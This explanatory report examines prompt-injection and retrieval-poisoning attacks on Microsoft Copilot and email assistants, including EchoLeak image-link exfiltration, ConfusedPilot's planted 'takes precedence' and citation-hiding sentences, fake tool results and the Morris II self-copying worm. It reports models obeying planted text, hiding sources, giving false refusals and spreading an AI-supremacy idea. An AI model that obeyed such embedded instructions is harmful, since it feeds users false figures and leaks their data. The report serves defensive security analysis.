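*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion in a larger test of 13 search models on 14 datasets. The five models trained on passages that people had marked as relevant favoured machine-written text on every dataset, although 9 of the 70 differences weren't statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results. Huang and colleagues think the bias comes from an accidental pattern in the training data. The passages marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and use more specific words than the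 rest. Machine-written text has the same traits, which a search model can learn to treat as signs of relevance.

It is less clear how much of the preference comes from fluency. Huang and colleagues examined 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents and found only a tiny correlation between how predictable a text was and how high it scored. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the search models themselves and found that it agreed with relevance about as often as expected by chance. Both groups also found that training produces the bias, and that finding is better supported. Whether Copilot's index favours Copilot's drafts would depend on how Microsoft trained it. Even if it does, the preference is for machine-written text, internal or not, so a supplier's PDF drafted with ChatGPT would also benefit.

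Text extraction then removes the white formatting, which was the clue that somebody had hidden the passage. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) also describes this loss of formatting. Extraction removes it first from the market analysis and again from Ben's report, where Copilot had reproduced it.

Copilot places passages from different files side by side in its context window. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that search repeatedly as they work, describes this step formally. When the model reaches a conclusion c, the system's working memory M becomes M ∪ {c}, meaning that c is added to what was already there. Retrieved text is added in the same way, so the model's own conclusions and a stranger's sentences are stored together, and the formula doesn't require a record of who wrote what.

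A developer can add such a record, for example by putting a file name or source label next to each passage. Ahmed and colleagues built one of their three defences around this idea, ranking sources by origin when the system assembles the context. They argue that models often trust retrieved content implicitly because it arrives by a route that the system controls. That fits the explanation that Copilot treats outside and internal files much alike. But in Carla's case, an accurate label would read "quarterly report, by Ben, finance team", so even a model that ranked sources perfectly would give the website's payload the rank of a colleague's work.

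The loss becomes permanent when Ben saves the draft under his own name. Until then, Copilot's citations might still lead him back to the market analysis. Afterward, the file's properties show Ben, the date and the folder, which is accurate for the file but misleading about one paragraph in it.

Windows can record that a file came from outside. When somebody downloads a document, the browser normally attaches the Mark of the Web, a small tag that Windows stores alongside the file's contents. Word opens marked documents in Protected View, a read-only mode, and blocks their macros, which are small programs inside the document. The mark applies to the file as a whole, not to the sentences in it, and a Copilot draft is a new file, so the draft probably starts without a mark unless Microsoft has built in a rule for passing it on. An administrator could check by drafting from a marked document and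 inspecting the result. Even if the mark carried over, it would have limited effect on this kind of attack, because a plain-text payload needs no macros and works when the assistant reads it.

Another experiment by Chang and colleagues suggests what can happen when an intermediary hides where something came from. They planted a hostile email in a real archive of company mail, containing instructions for an AI agent to run a program that leaked private login keys. When a single agent based on GPT-4o both read the mail and ran programs, it obeyed in 2 to 4 percent of runs. When they split the work between one agent that searched the mail and another that ran the code, the rate rose to between 72 and 80 percent. They suggest that the agent running the code never saw the hostile email and treated the instructions as harmless because they came from a teammate. Ben's report is a similar intermediary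 between the website and Carla's Copilot.

The parallel has limits. Chang and colleagues rewrote the payload for the divided system, so the division of labour wasn't the only change. The rise was also much smaller with GPT-4o-mini, from about a quarter of runs to around 40 percent, and both models date from 2024. Unlike the agent that ran the code, Carla's Copilot sees the payload itself, so Ben's report hides only where the payload came from.

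### Who relaxes once the file is internal

Only filters that depend on a file's origin become less effective when the file is internal. A label for external senders, or a setting that keeps outside emails out of Copilot's sources, doesn't apply when the file comes from Ben. A classifier that examines content has the same chance of catching the payload in Ben's report as in the market analysis. A filter that checks only what the user types will miss it in both, as Ahmed and colleagues note.

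Administrators face a similar difficulty. They can exclude a SharePoint site from the index, which would be sensible for a site full of suppliers' documents. But after one hop, the payload is in the finance team's own folder, and excluding that would remove much of the reason for paying for Copilot.

The advice to employees also depends partly on where a document came from. Carla could follow Måløy's advice about outside documents and still use Ben's report. Måløy's advice about reviewing Copilot's drafts would cover the report, but only if she knows Copilot wrote it. ACORD's *Copilot Can See Invisible Ink*, a notice from an organisation that sets data standards for insurers, asks people to know where their documents came from and to give Copilot's output "a quick read" before sharing it. Carla thinks she knows where the report came from, and a quick read is unlikely to catch the halved figures.

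Older psychology research suggests that colleagues may become less careful as time passes and copies accumulate. A 1951 study by Hovland and Weiss, cited in *Hearsay or Fact?*, found that people discount information from an untrustworthy source when they first receive it, but that the discount fades. Ben may have been wary of the market analysis in April and by July remember only the number. Repetition also affects people much as it affected the models. Schuster and colleagues cite research in which people rated a statement as more accurate after a single repetition, and a study in which this effect outweighed what people knew about the source.

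Neither line of research involved office workers checking AI drafts, so the findings give reason to expect that staff check internal files less carefully, but not to say how much less. A firm could estimate the difference fairly cheaply by planting harmless errors in a set of drafts, varying whether the first page names a colleague, Copilot or a supplier, and counting how many errors staff find under each name.

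## Marking outside email as outside in Outlook

In August 2024 Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, showed at the Black Hat conference how an outsider could change Copilot's answers by sending an email. In the demonstration, an employee asked Copilot for a supplier's bank details, and Copilot gave the attacker's account instead. The attacker had no access to the company's systems and needed only an employee's email address.

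*Living off Microsoft Copilot* (Bargury, 2024) quotes Nadella as saying that tens of thousands of employees were using Copilot in an early access programme, at customers that included 40 percent of the Fortune 100. Its slides list Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint, the calendar, Outlook and Bing's web search as Copilot's sources. Outlook accepts text from strangers by design, so anybody who knows Ben's address can put a message in his mailbox, even a supplier who can't save a file in his finance folder. Small pilots are exposed too, because all their users can receive email, although one slide repeats the common reassurance that a pilot with only 100 users is low risk.

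A careful clerk who gets new bank details by email checks who sent them and then phones the supplier. Copilot instead used the message much as it might have used the firm's own payment records. Mail systems can generally identify messages from outside, but that didn't stop Copilot from giving the wrong account.

### EchoLeak and the ways out of the company

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attack that sent data out of the company, whereas Bargury's brought in a false answer.

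The attacker sends Ben an email containing a payload. Ben doesn't have to open the email. Later he asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files on the same subject. The payload is an instruction for the model to pick out the most sensitive details in the context window and put them in the web address of an image. When Ben's browser tries to load the image, it sends that address, including the details, to the attacker. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't click on anything, although Ben does have to use Copilot.

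The permission check worked correctly, since Ben was entitled to read every file. Three other safeguards failed. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let the email through because its text was addressed to a human and didn't look like an order to an AI. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The third safeguard was a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a web page may load images. As Willison (2025) explains, the list included a wide range of Microsoft Teams addresses, one of which would forward a request to any other site. The attacker could also get Copilot to leave the email out of its citations, so Ben wouldn't have found it by checking the sources.

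Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and customers didn't have to do anything. It hasn't published a detailed account of the repair, but a post it published a month later on indirect prompt injection describes the general approach. Microsoft assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to block the harm they could do. After security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, the company blocked that route and then others, including certain untrusted links. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it.

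Blocking a route is stronger than filtering for payloads, because the block holds even if the model follows the payload's instructions in full. But it only works for routes that Microsoft has thought of. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which relies on reporting by BleepingComputer, describes three more attacks that each began with a single unopened email. Researchers found them more than a year after EchoLeak. One sent data out through an image address, one through a link to a saved file, and one through code run in a sandbox, a closed environment. Microsoft had documented a block on outbound traffic from the sandbox, but the block failed. The company patched the three routes between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and Cato knew of no real-world use of the attacks.

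Even blocking all outgoing data wouldn't have helped the employee in Bargury's demonstration, because the harm came from a false answer, which didn't require any data to leave.

### The three Outlook findings

Måløy's second *Context Collapse* post, on Outlook, describes both kinds of harm. He sent emails from outside the organisation that contained hidden instructions. iTnews reports that, in separate cases, these emails made Copilot give the wrong times for calendar events in a daily summary, put internal material into a reply addressed to the attacker, and falsely report that the organisation was under cyberattack.

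The false cyberattack used a fabricated tool result. When an assistant looks something up, for example in a calendar, it sends a request to another program and gets the answer back as text in the context window. An attacker can write an email that resembles such an answer, and the model may then treat it as a security system's report of an attack. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify who is speaking largely by style. Lookup results also make a good disguise, since Shapira and colleagues found them to be among the most persuasive sources.

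Permiso, a security company, got a similar result in its own tests, where text added to an email made Copilot show a convincing security alert in its summary. The company worries that employees trust such an alert because it appears in Copilot's own window, even though they might have been suspicious of the same words in an email from a stranger. Permiso also found that Copilot behaved differently in Outlook's summary feature, the Copilot side pane and Teams, so a test in one of them is weak evidence about the others.

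Human approval should help most when Copilot drafts a reply to the attacker, because Ben has to press send. But if a supplier asks about next year's order, a good reply may well include some internal information. Ben would have to notice that Copilot had included too much, in a draft he asked for to save time.

Microsoft published an advisory on 14 July 2026, the same day it upgraded the model in Word. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* (2026) credits Måløy, lists no known exploitation, and rates the flaw's severity at 6.3 out of 10. Although "tampering" is a harm to integrity, Microsoft rated the impact on integrity low and the impact on confidentiality high, so most of the score comes from confidentiality. Under the standard scoring formula, the same flaw would score 3.5 if it leaked nothing. A security team that fixes flaws in order of severity score would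 therefore leave an attack that only falsifies text until late, even if the false text were a bank account number.

### What the external-sender mark adds

According to the advisory, customers must act to resolve the vulnerability. An administrator has to turn on external sender tagging using Exchange Online PowerShell, a command-line tool for managing Microsoft's hosted email service. Outlook then shows employees an "External" tag on messages from outside the organisation. The tag helps people spot, for example, an outside message that claims to be from the finance director.

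According to the advisory, the mark also identifies untrusted content, which lets Microsoft's mitigations "isolate and safely process" that content before Copilot receives it. This makes the mark an origin label, a machine-readable record of where content came from. Without it, these mitigations can't identify which messages to isolate.

The mark identifies the sender as outside the organisation. It doesn't show whether the message is hostile, and most marked messages will be harmless. This makes it cruder than a filter that looks for payloads, but also harder to evade. In the Word test, Måløy got past Microsoft's first fix by rewording the payload. Rewording an email doesn't change where it came from, so the mark stays on. An attacker can still try to find wording that gets past whatever Microsoft does with marked text.

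Because the mark depends on the sender, some outside text will arrive without it. If Carla forwards a supplier's email to Ben, Outlook would normally treat the new message as internal because it comes from Carla. The same is true of messages sent by an attacker who has taken over her account. Administrators can also exempt senders they trust, such as a payroll provider, which presumably removes the protection for Copilot along with the tag. A firm that turns the mark on should also find out whether it covers messages already in its mailboxes, because Copilot can retrieve old emails too.

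It's unclear why Microsoft left the setting to customers. Exchange must already be able to distinguish outside messages from inside ones, since one command starts the tagging. Microsoft may have left the choice to customers because the tag changes what every employee sees in Outlook, or because some firms need to decide who counts as an outsider, such as those that work with many contractors or have just bought another company. Microsoft could have avoided the first problem by giving Copilot the label without showing it to employees.

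The fix for Måløy's memory finding, from the first part of the series, needed no such step. iTnews reports that Microsoft rolled it out to every tenant. CyberInsider's *Microsoft Copilot for Word vulnerable to self propagating worm like attack* (2026) says that Microsoft's mitigations addressed the issues in both of the first two parts, but for Outlook this is true only of tenants where the mark is on. A firm whose administrators missed the advisory may still be exposed, although the public record lists an official fix.

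The preview control from the end of August is stricter because it keeps outside emails out of Copilot's source material. The model never receives a hostile outside email, so the protection doesn't depend on the model handling it correctly. But Ben could no longer ask Copilot to compare three suppliers' emailed offers, which is the sort of work he wants it for. The mark is meant to let Copilot read the offers without following any instructions in them.

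### How well spotlighting works

Microsoft doesn't name the mitigations that rely on the mark. Spotlighting is a likely candidate because it requires the system to know which text is untrusted. Copilot could apply it to everything it retrieves, but then it would treat the firm's style guide as untrusted, just like the supplier's email.

Spotlighting can mark outside text with delimiters, a special character or encoding. The delimiters have to be random because an attacker who knew them could write a fake end marker and make the text after it look trusted. A special character between the words marks every part of a long email. Encoding can use base64, which turns the text into letters, digits and symbols that a person can't easily read. A capable model can decode it and is unlikely to confuse it with Ben's own request, but a weaker model may make decoding mistakes and write a worse summary.

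Hines and colleagues at Microsoft introduced spotlighting in 2024 and tested it on GPT models. They reported that it cut the attack success rate from more than 50 percent to below 2 percent, with little effect on how well the models did their tasks.

That is a large improvement, but a 2 percent success rate can still be dangerous because an attacker can send many emails. If each email had an independent 2 percent chance of success, an attacker who sent 50 would have a 64 percent chance that at least one worked. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one email will probably resist a near copy, and 50 strange messages might attract attention. But emails cost almost nothing to send, and the attacker can spread them across many employees.

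A bigger problem is that attackers can adapt to the defence. Microsoft tested this in a public contest, LLMail-Inject, in which participants tried to get hostile emails past the defences of a simulated email assistant, which included spotlighting. More than 800 people took part, and Microsoft released a dataset of over 370,000 of their prompts. The contest was closer to a real attack than a test with a fixed list of payloads, because participants could change a failed email and try again.

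*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences, including spotlighting, with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although success rates in the original evaluations were mostly near zero. Those low rates may well have been accurate for the attacks used at the time, but they didn't measure how a defence would perform against someone who had studied it and looked for a way around it.

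These results don't give a success rate for Copilot, which combines several defences and has changed since. The researchers could also make many attempts and learn from each failure, while a stranger who emails Ben usually can't see what Copilot did with the message. But an attacker with a Copilot licence could practise on his own mailbox first. A firm shouldn't count on spotlighting to stop someone who has practised this way, though it probably stops most payloads from other attackers.

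### When the email becomes an internal note

Suppose Ben receives a supplier's email that contains a payload. Outlook marks the email as external, and Copilot summarises it without following the payload's instructions. Ben then asks Copilot to turn the email into a note for the finance folder.

The mark records whether a message's sender is inside or outside the organization, but the note has no sender because it is a new file with Ben as its author. The advisory covers what happens to an email before Copilot receives it and doesn't mention what Copilot writes afterwards. The note never arrives as mail, so it also bypasses the inspection of incoming mail that Defender for Office 365 provides, according to The Hacker News.

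If Ben asked for a short summary, it probably left out the payload. But if he asked Copilot to keep the supplier's full text for the record, Copilot would copy the payload into the note without obeying it. With spotlighting, the model is told not to follow instructions in outside text, but it can copy them without breaking that rule. Carla's Copilot could then read the note months later, with nothing to show that part of it came from outside.

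A false claim can survive even a short summary. Spotlighting is meant to stop Copilot from following instructions in outside text while still letting it use the information there, since otherwise it couldn't summarise an email. If the supplier's email gives a new bank account, a colleague's accurate note about the email will include it, perhaps without saying where it came from. When Carla later asks where to send a payment, Copilot could find that note and give her the attacker's account, as in Bargury's demonstration, even though the mark and spotlighting had both worked.

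The Word test doesn't show whether the mark carries over into a note, because it began with a downloaded document, which never had an email mark. A direct test would start with a marked email, have Copilot turn it into a note, and check whether the next Copilot session still treats the copied text as external. Unless Microsoft documents that the mark carries over, a firm should assume that it protects Copilot only when Copilot reads the email itself.

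## ConfusedPilot and the misleading document planted by an insider

Labeling outside email does nothing about a file that a colleague wrote. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) shows how an employee with ordinary permission to save files could change what Copilot told a co-worker. A team from the University of Texas at Austin presented the study in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The five researchers included Ayush RoyChowdhury, a master's student, and Mohit Tiwari, who is also chief executive of the data security company Symmetry Systems.

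### The false sales report

The researchers stored their documents in SharePoint and questioned the commercial version of Copilot for Microsoft 365, with its normal security features on. They filled the drive with texts from HotpotQA, a public dataset for question-answering research. In their scenario, an imaginary company sells fleece jackets in a town called Whoville. Alice has written the genuine sales report for the fourth quarter. Eve writes a false one and shares it with Alice and Bob, as any employee might. Bob then asks Copilot how sales are going.

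Eve's first attempt failed because her report had only wrong numbers. She then added a sentence saying that her report took precedence over every other document, and Copilot answered only from her report and never mentioned Alice's. The sentence worked equally well at the beginning, middle or end of the report. The researchers list other versions, some of which combine an order with a claim, such as that the figures are the most recent. A filter can't simply block such claims, because genuine company policies often include a statement that they replace earlier ones.

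Copilot still named Eve and linked to her file, so Bob could have checked the source. But when a second added sentence gave privacy as a reason not to cite the report, Copilot left the citation out. Bob could reject any answer without a source, but then he would have no usable answer from Copilot on this subject.

A third sentence labelled the planted report confidential. Copilot then told Bob that it couldn't answer because of a security policy, although Alice's report had no such label and Bob was allowed to read it. RoyChowdhury and colleagues think the model applied the label to everything in its context window. Eve could keep Bob from getting Alice's figures through Copilot without editing Alice's file, though Bob could still find Alice's report himself if he knew to look for it.

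The answers printed in the paper don't quite match the false report. Eve's report gives North Whoville's revenue as $1.1 million, but Copilot's answer gives $11.1 million and adds a plan to close the company's sales operations in the town, which the report doesn't mention. Copilot may have mixed in other material or made something up, or the researchers may have shortened the documents for print. The examples are good evidence that Eve's sentences changed the answers, but weak evidence of the exact wording Bob would see. The paper also gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often the attack failed.

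ConfusedPilot measures how long the attacks took to work. With one false document among 100 genuine ones on the subject, Copilot's answer changed after 74 seconds. With 50 false documents among 500 genuine ones, it took 406 seconds. Attacks that made Copilot refuse to answer took longest, up to 712 seconds. Planting more documents slowed the attack, which the researchers attribute to the extra indexing.

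Those delays are much shorter than a day, which is how often Microsoft now says it indexes new files on shared sites. Copilot may have found Eve's file by another route, such as Bob's personal index or an ordinary keyword search, or Microsoft may have changed the system since. Either way, a firm shouldn't count on having a day to find a planted file before Copilot uses it.

### What an insider gains from Copilot

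If Eve emailed Bob the false report, he would know it came from her and might compare it with Alice's. When Copilot gives him the false figures instead, he may never open Eve's file. Colleagues who ask about jacket sales may get the same figures if she has shared the file with them too.

Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning*, a post from the same month, describes a similar test. An employee called Jane shares a Word file with her co-worker Kris, who doesn't open it or know about it. When Kris asks Copilot who will be the next chief executive of Microsoft, Copilot gives him the false name from Jane's file. It cites the file as its source, with Jane as the author.

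Jane did not need to add a sentence suppressing other documents, presumably because no genuine company file answered the question, whereas Eve had to compete with Alice's report. An attacker might therefore find it easiest to lie about subjects on which the company has written little. However, Jane tailored her text to a single question, while Eve's added sentence would work for almost any question about jacket sales.

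An insider who plants a file takes a personal risk that a stranger sending emails doesn't, because the file shows whose account saved it. Hiding the citation or using another person's account reduces this risk. Mandy (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, a write-up for Symmetry Systems, points out that any account that can save files where Copilot looks for them would work, and that outside partners may have such accounts. The study therefore also applies to an outsider who has stolen one employee's password.

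RoyChowdhury's team advises companies to control who can add documents, separate sensitive data and check what is already stored. On their web page, SPARK Lab's *ConfusedPilot*, the researchers call badly configured access control and data security the main culprit. That doesn't fit the demonstration well, because Eve might well have a legitimate reason to save a sales report in the folder. The paper's other explanation, that the model receives instructions and data as one text, fits better. Tighter permissions would still reduce the number of people who could plant a document.

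A stricter option is to stop most employees from adding anything to the collection. David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro told The Stack, a technology news site, that RAG works better with a closed store of documents. This restriction would probably have stopped Eve, but it would work better for a collection of approved policies than for Copilot, which people use because it can draw on the files they are working on.

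### How well the confused deputy fits

ConfusedPilot is named after the confused deputy, a computer security problem in which a program with broad permissions misuses them at the prompting of someone with narrower ones. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), illustrates it with a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler belonged to Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. It kept usage statistics in its own directory, so it had permission to write there, and the same directory held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and when one of them gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

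The user had no right to change that file himself. According to Hardy, the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file. He had no token for the billing records, so he couldn't direct the compiler to them.

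Like the compiler, Copilot does something for Eve that she can't do herself. She has no right to edit Bob's answers or delete Alice's report, but she gets Copilot to give Bob false figures and leave out Alice's. Her text and Bob's question both steer Copilot, which doesn't distinguish between them.

The comparison is weaker on permissions. Copilot has no wider rights than Bob, and it doesn't misuse them in a way that SharePoint could detect. The operating system would have blocked the compiler's action if it had checked the permissions of the user who made the request. SharePoint would allow Copilot's access even with that check, because Eve is allowed to write her report and Bob is allowed to read it.

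Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) formally defines what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks, and relates this to integrity in the flow of information. Eve's attack clearly violates that standard, because her false report determines Bob's answer.

EchoLeak, the email attack that sent company data to an outsider, fits Hardy's story more closely, because the attacker had no access to the files and used an employee's Copilot to reach them. An insider's attack would also fit if planted text made Bob's Copilot change a file that Eve could only read. RoyChowdhury's team didn't test this, but it matters more now. Microsoft's *Copilot in SharePoint will start rolling out to all tenants* announces a preview, beginning in mid-June 2026, in which Copilot can create and update documents for users with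 edit permission.

Hardy's remedy is hard to apply to a language model. The compiler received each file name as a separate input, so a programmer could attach an authority to each one, but a language model has no such separate inputs. In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described prompt injection as exploiting an "inherently confusable deputy", and it doubts that any measure will remove the problem entirely. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and the damage, and to reconsider using a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

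### When Eve deletes her report

In another of the study's attacks, Copilot kept using the false report after Eve had deleted it from SharePoint, because Copilot searches an index rather than the files themselves. The index kept passages from her report until its next update. When Bob asked about sales before that update, Copilot found the old passages, and its final compliance check didn't test whether the source still existed. Bob received the false figures with a link that led to an error page, and in the printed example Copilot named Alice as the author.

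Copilot answers quickly because it searches a stored index. If it rebuilt the index from the current files for every question, Bob would wait much longer and Microsoft would need far more computing power. But when files in the folder change, the index is out of date until it is updated.

In the study, Copilot kept using the file in text answers for an average of 42 seconds after Eve deleted it. When she removed the false passage but kept the file, Copilot kept using the passage for 74 seconds. For 39 seconds after the removal, it could also write a new document from the passage, but it couldn't write one from a file she had deleted.

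Mandy warns that false information may persist after a company removes the document and could lead to a series of poor decisions over time. The measurements don't support this for the index alone, since Bob would have to ask his question within about a minute of the removal. Mandy also describes Copilot as retaining the instructions, which suggests that the model has learned something, but in this attack only the index retained them. Saved memories, which Microsoft says persist across sessions, are a different mechanism.

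The same delay can expose secrets. If somebody gives Bob access to a confidential file by mistake, Copilot may index it before the owner notices. The researchers found that Copilot could still use the confidential content for 164 seconds after the owner deleted the file, and for 183 seconds after the owner removed only the confidential passage. They don't report a time for when the owner keeps the file unchanged but withdraws Bob's access, which is probably the more common fix.

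These times are for SharePoint in 2024. Microsoft's current documentation on semantic indexing gives the time it takes for new and edited files to enter the index, but not for deleted ones to leave it. The delay may be much longer for data that Copilot draws from other companies' systems through connectors. Microsoft warns that it may not detect a deletion there immediately and advises administrators to schedule checks less than 14 days apart.

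A stale index is fairly easy to repair because one update removes every passage from a deleted file, and nobody has to know which passages were false. Copies in other files are harder to remove, as the Word test showed, because an index update keeps them and somebody has to find each one.

### How a false figure can outlast the index

RoyChowdhury's team also describes how the false figures could spread by copying. Bob gets them from Copilot and puts them in his own document. Eve then deletes her report, which disappears from the index a minute later, but Copilot can still retrieve Bob's document for a colleague.

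Bob's document contains the false figures but probably not Eve's added sentences, because her report included no instruction to reproduce them. It is therefore not a carrier, only an ordinary false document of the kind that failed in Eve's first attempt. If Alice's report turns up in the same search, Copilot has no instruction to ignore it. Copilot could still repeat the false figures if Alice's report is missing from the results, or if several colleagues' documents repeat them. In Måløy's Word test, the payload copied itself, so the second report could do everything the first one did.

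*ConfusedPilot* reports successfully combining two of the attacks, the false report and the use of deleted content. It doesn't measure how many further documents included the false figures or how many people read them, and the whole test took place in a made-up company. Its claim that such attacks can spread across an enterprise is plausible, but the evidence is a worked example.

### Microsoft's response and later evidence

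Microsoft contacted the researchers after the DEF CON talk, according to Mandy. The Stack asked the company for comment but printed no reply. In *ConfusedPilot Attack Can Manipulate RAG-Based AI Systems* (2024), an article for the security news site Dark Reading, Montalbano writes that Microsoft didn't immediately respond. She also credits the company with practical mitigation strategies, but Mandy, whose account she draws on, credits the researchers. None of these writers says whether Microsoft changed Copilot because of the study.

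No retest of the five attacks on a current Copilot appears to have been published. Microsoft has since replaced the underlying models and added defences against injected instructions, so Eve's exact sentences may well fail today. Måløy's results from July 2026 suggest that other wordings could still work, though he tested drafting in Word rather than questions about files in SharePoint. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), a paper on detecting planted documents, still cites the Zenity demonstration as proof that one document can "reliably" mislead Copilot, but Zenity's post shows a single successful attempt, made in 2024.

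## Self-copying instructions in email assistants and code repositories

In ConfusedPilot, Bob's document could repeat Eve's false figures but not the sentences that made Copilot prefer them, so a second copy would have been weaker than the first. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) had already designed an email that avoided this limitation by including in its payload an instruction to reproduce the payload in whatever the assistant wrote next. They called it Morris II, after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. The results below come from the paper's January 2025 revision.

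### How Morris II moves between mailboxes

Suppose a stranger sends Ben an email containing the payload. Ben's email program stores it in the database that his assistant searches. A week later, Ben asks the assistant to draft a reply to Carla. The assistant retrieves the stored emails that most resemble Carla's message, and if the stranger's is among them, the payload enters the model's context window. The model writes a normal reply, then adds private details from the other retrieved emails and a copy of the payload. Once Ben sends the reply, Carla's email program stores it too, and her assistant can repeat the process. The same thing can happen when Ben asks the assistant to write a new email from a subject line or expand a short draft.

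The attacker does nothing after sending the first email and receives nothing. The payload controls only the text of a draft, while the email program sets the recipient, so the private details reach whoever Ben was writing to. Cohen and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as embarrassing the users.

Like EchoLeak, Morris II is a zero-click attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the email program must still index, retrieve and process the message automatically. It adds that the Morris II study showed the worm was feasible, but that nobody had observed it on public email systems.

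### What the laboratory test measured

The researchers built their own email assistant and gave it 100 emails from each of 20 employees at Enron, an American energy company whose internal email became public after it collapsed. They added the hostile message to each mailbox. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote 1,000 drafts for each of the three ways of using the assistant.

The researchers counted the payload as copied only if it appeared in the draft word for word. This was a strict test, since a slightly altered payload might still work. Their test for the leak was looser, because one private detail was enough. With 20 emails in the context window, retrieval, copying and the leak all succeeded in about one draft in five when the assistant was replying or expanding a draft. The rate was lower when the assistant had only a subject line to search with.

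Retrieval probably caused most of the failures, because the model almost always obeyed the message once it had it. An assistant that picked 20 emails at random from a mailbox of about 100 would include any given email 20 percent of the time, so the assistant seems to have retrieved the hostile message little more often than it would have by chance. Retrieval also varied with the message's opening. When the assistant retrieved 70 percent of the mailbox, it included a hostile message that opened with a paragraph about Enron 77.1 percent of the time, but one that opened with a friendly greeting only 19.5 percent of the time.

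A real mailbox might hold 10,000 emails, and 20 random picks would include a given message only 0.2 percent of the time, so an attacker would need to write about something Ben often discusses, much as Måløy's payload needed a market analysis around it. The result also depends on the search model. With 60 percent of the mailbox retrieved, the hostile message turned up 57.1 percent of the time with Google's model and 34.7 percent with a mid-sized alternative.

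Retrieving more emails gives the payload more chances to enter the context window, but it also made the leaked data less accurate. In a test limited to email addresses, 26 percent of the addresses the model listed were wrong when it retrieved 10 emails, and 37 percent were wrong when it retrieved 100. The model often made up an address from a person's name.

### Twenty hops

To see how long the payload could survive, the researchers arranged the 20 employees in a random order and had the assistant write an email for each in turn. Each new email became the hostile message in the next employee's context window. They did this with 50 different orders, for a total of 1,000 hops.

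The model both copied the payload and leaked data more than 90 percent of the time up to the eleventh hop, whether the context held 10 emails or 100. By the twentieth hop, the rate had fallen to between 40 and 80 percent, depending on context size. A chain that loses the exact payload is unlikely to recover it, so a 90 percent rate after 11 hops implies that the model copied it correctly about 99 percent of the time at each hop.

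The model made a large difference. With 10 emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at around 100 percent through all 20 hops, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64 percent.

This test assumes that the assistant retrieves the hostile message every time and that users send every draft as written, but a real attack could fail at either step. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a user could see both the payload and the leaked details. An attacker could make the payload invisible, but a list of colleagues' phone numbers at the bottom of a reply would still be hard to miss. The halved figures in the Word test were much less conspicuous.

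A later version of the work, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), renames the worm RAGworm and reports that each infected email program infected 20 new ones within one to three days. If this figure also assumes that people send every draft unread, the real number would be lower, but people would have to stop more than 95 percent of the infected emails to bring it below one new infection per program.

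These assistants were built for laboratory tests, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. One possible exception is Gemini Workspace, Google's AI tools for office work. According to Starlog, a website that summarises the researchers' published code, the code includes a full demonstration on Gemini Workspace. Such a demonstration would show that the chain can work in a commercial product, but not how often.

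Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Mind Viruses*. They had six AI agents work on a shared coding project and gave one of them an idea to spread by messaging the others. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 took up an ideology of AI supremacy, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread more easily. When the first agent could reach the others only through an intermediary, the idea often failed to spread from the intermediary to the others. A short warning in the agents' system instructions stopped nearly all spread, and Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

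The comparison with Morris II is loose because these agents had to adopt an idea and choose to promote it, whereas a drafting assistant only has to mistake a payload for a formatting rule. GPT-5.6 made that mistake in Måløy's test even though it is newer than GPT-5.4, so a model that resists strange ideologies may still follow mundane injected instructions.

### A detector that looks for copied text

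Cohen and colleagues also built a detector, the Virtual Donkey, which compares each new draft with the emails in the context window. A self-copying payload has to appear almost unchanged in the draft and in one of those emails, whereas an ordinary reply reuses only a few phrases. The detector calculates three standard measures of overlap, takes the highest value of each, and passes these to a small classifier. It doesn't use a second language model, so it needs little compute and avoids Måløy's objection to models that check other models.

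The researchers set the detector's alarm threshold low enough to catch every payload. At that setting, it wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of harmless drafts. Its results were less consistent on payloads and emails unlike those in its training data.

| Test material | Payloads caught, default threshold | False alarms, default threshold | False alarms when set to catch every payload |
|---|---|---|---|
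| Similar to the training data | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| New task: write like a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| New task: add a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| New task: advertise a shop | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| New wordings for overriding the model's rules | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Hillary Clinton's emails instead of Enron's | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

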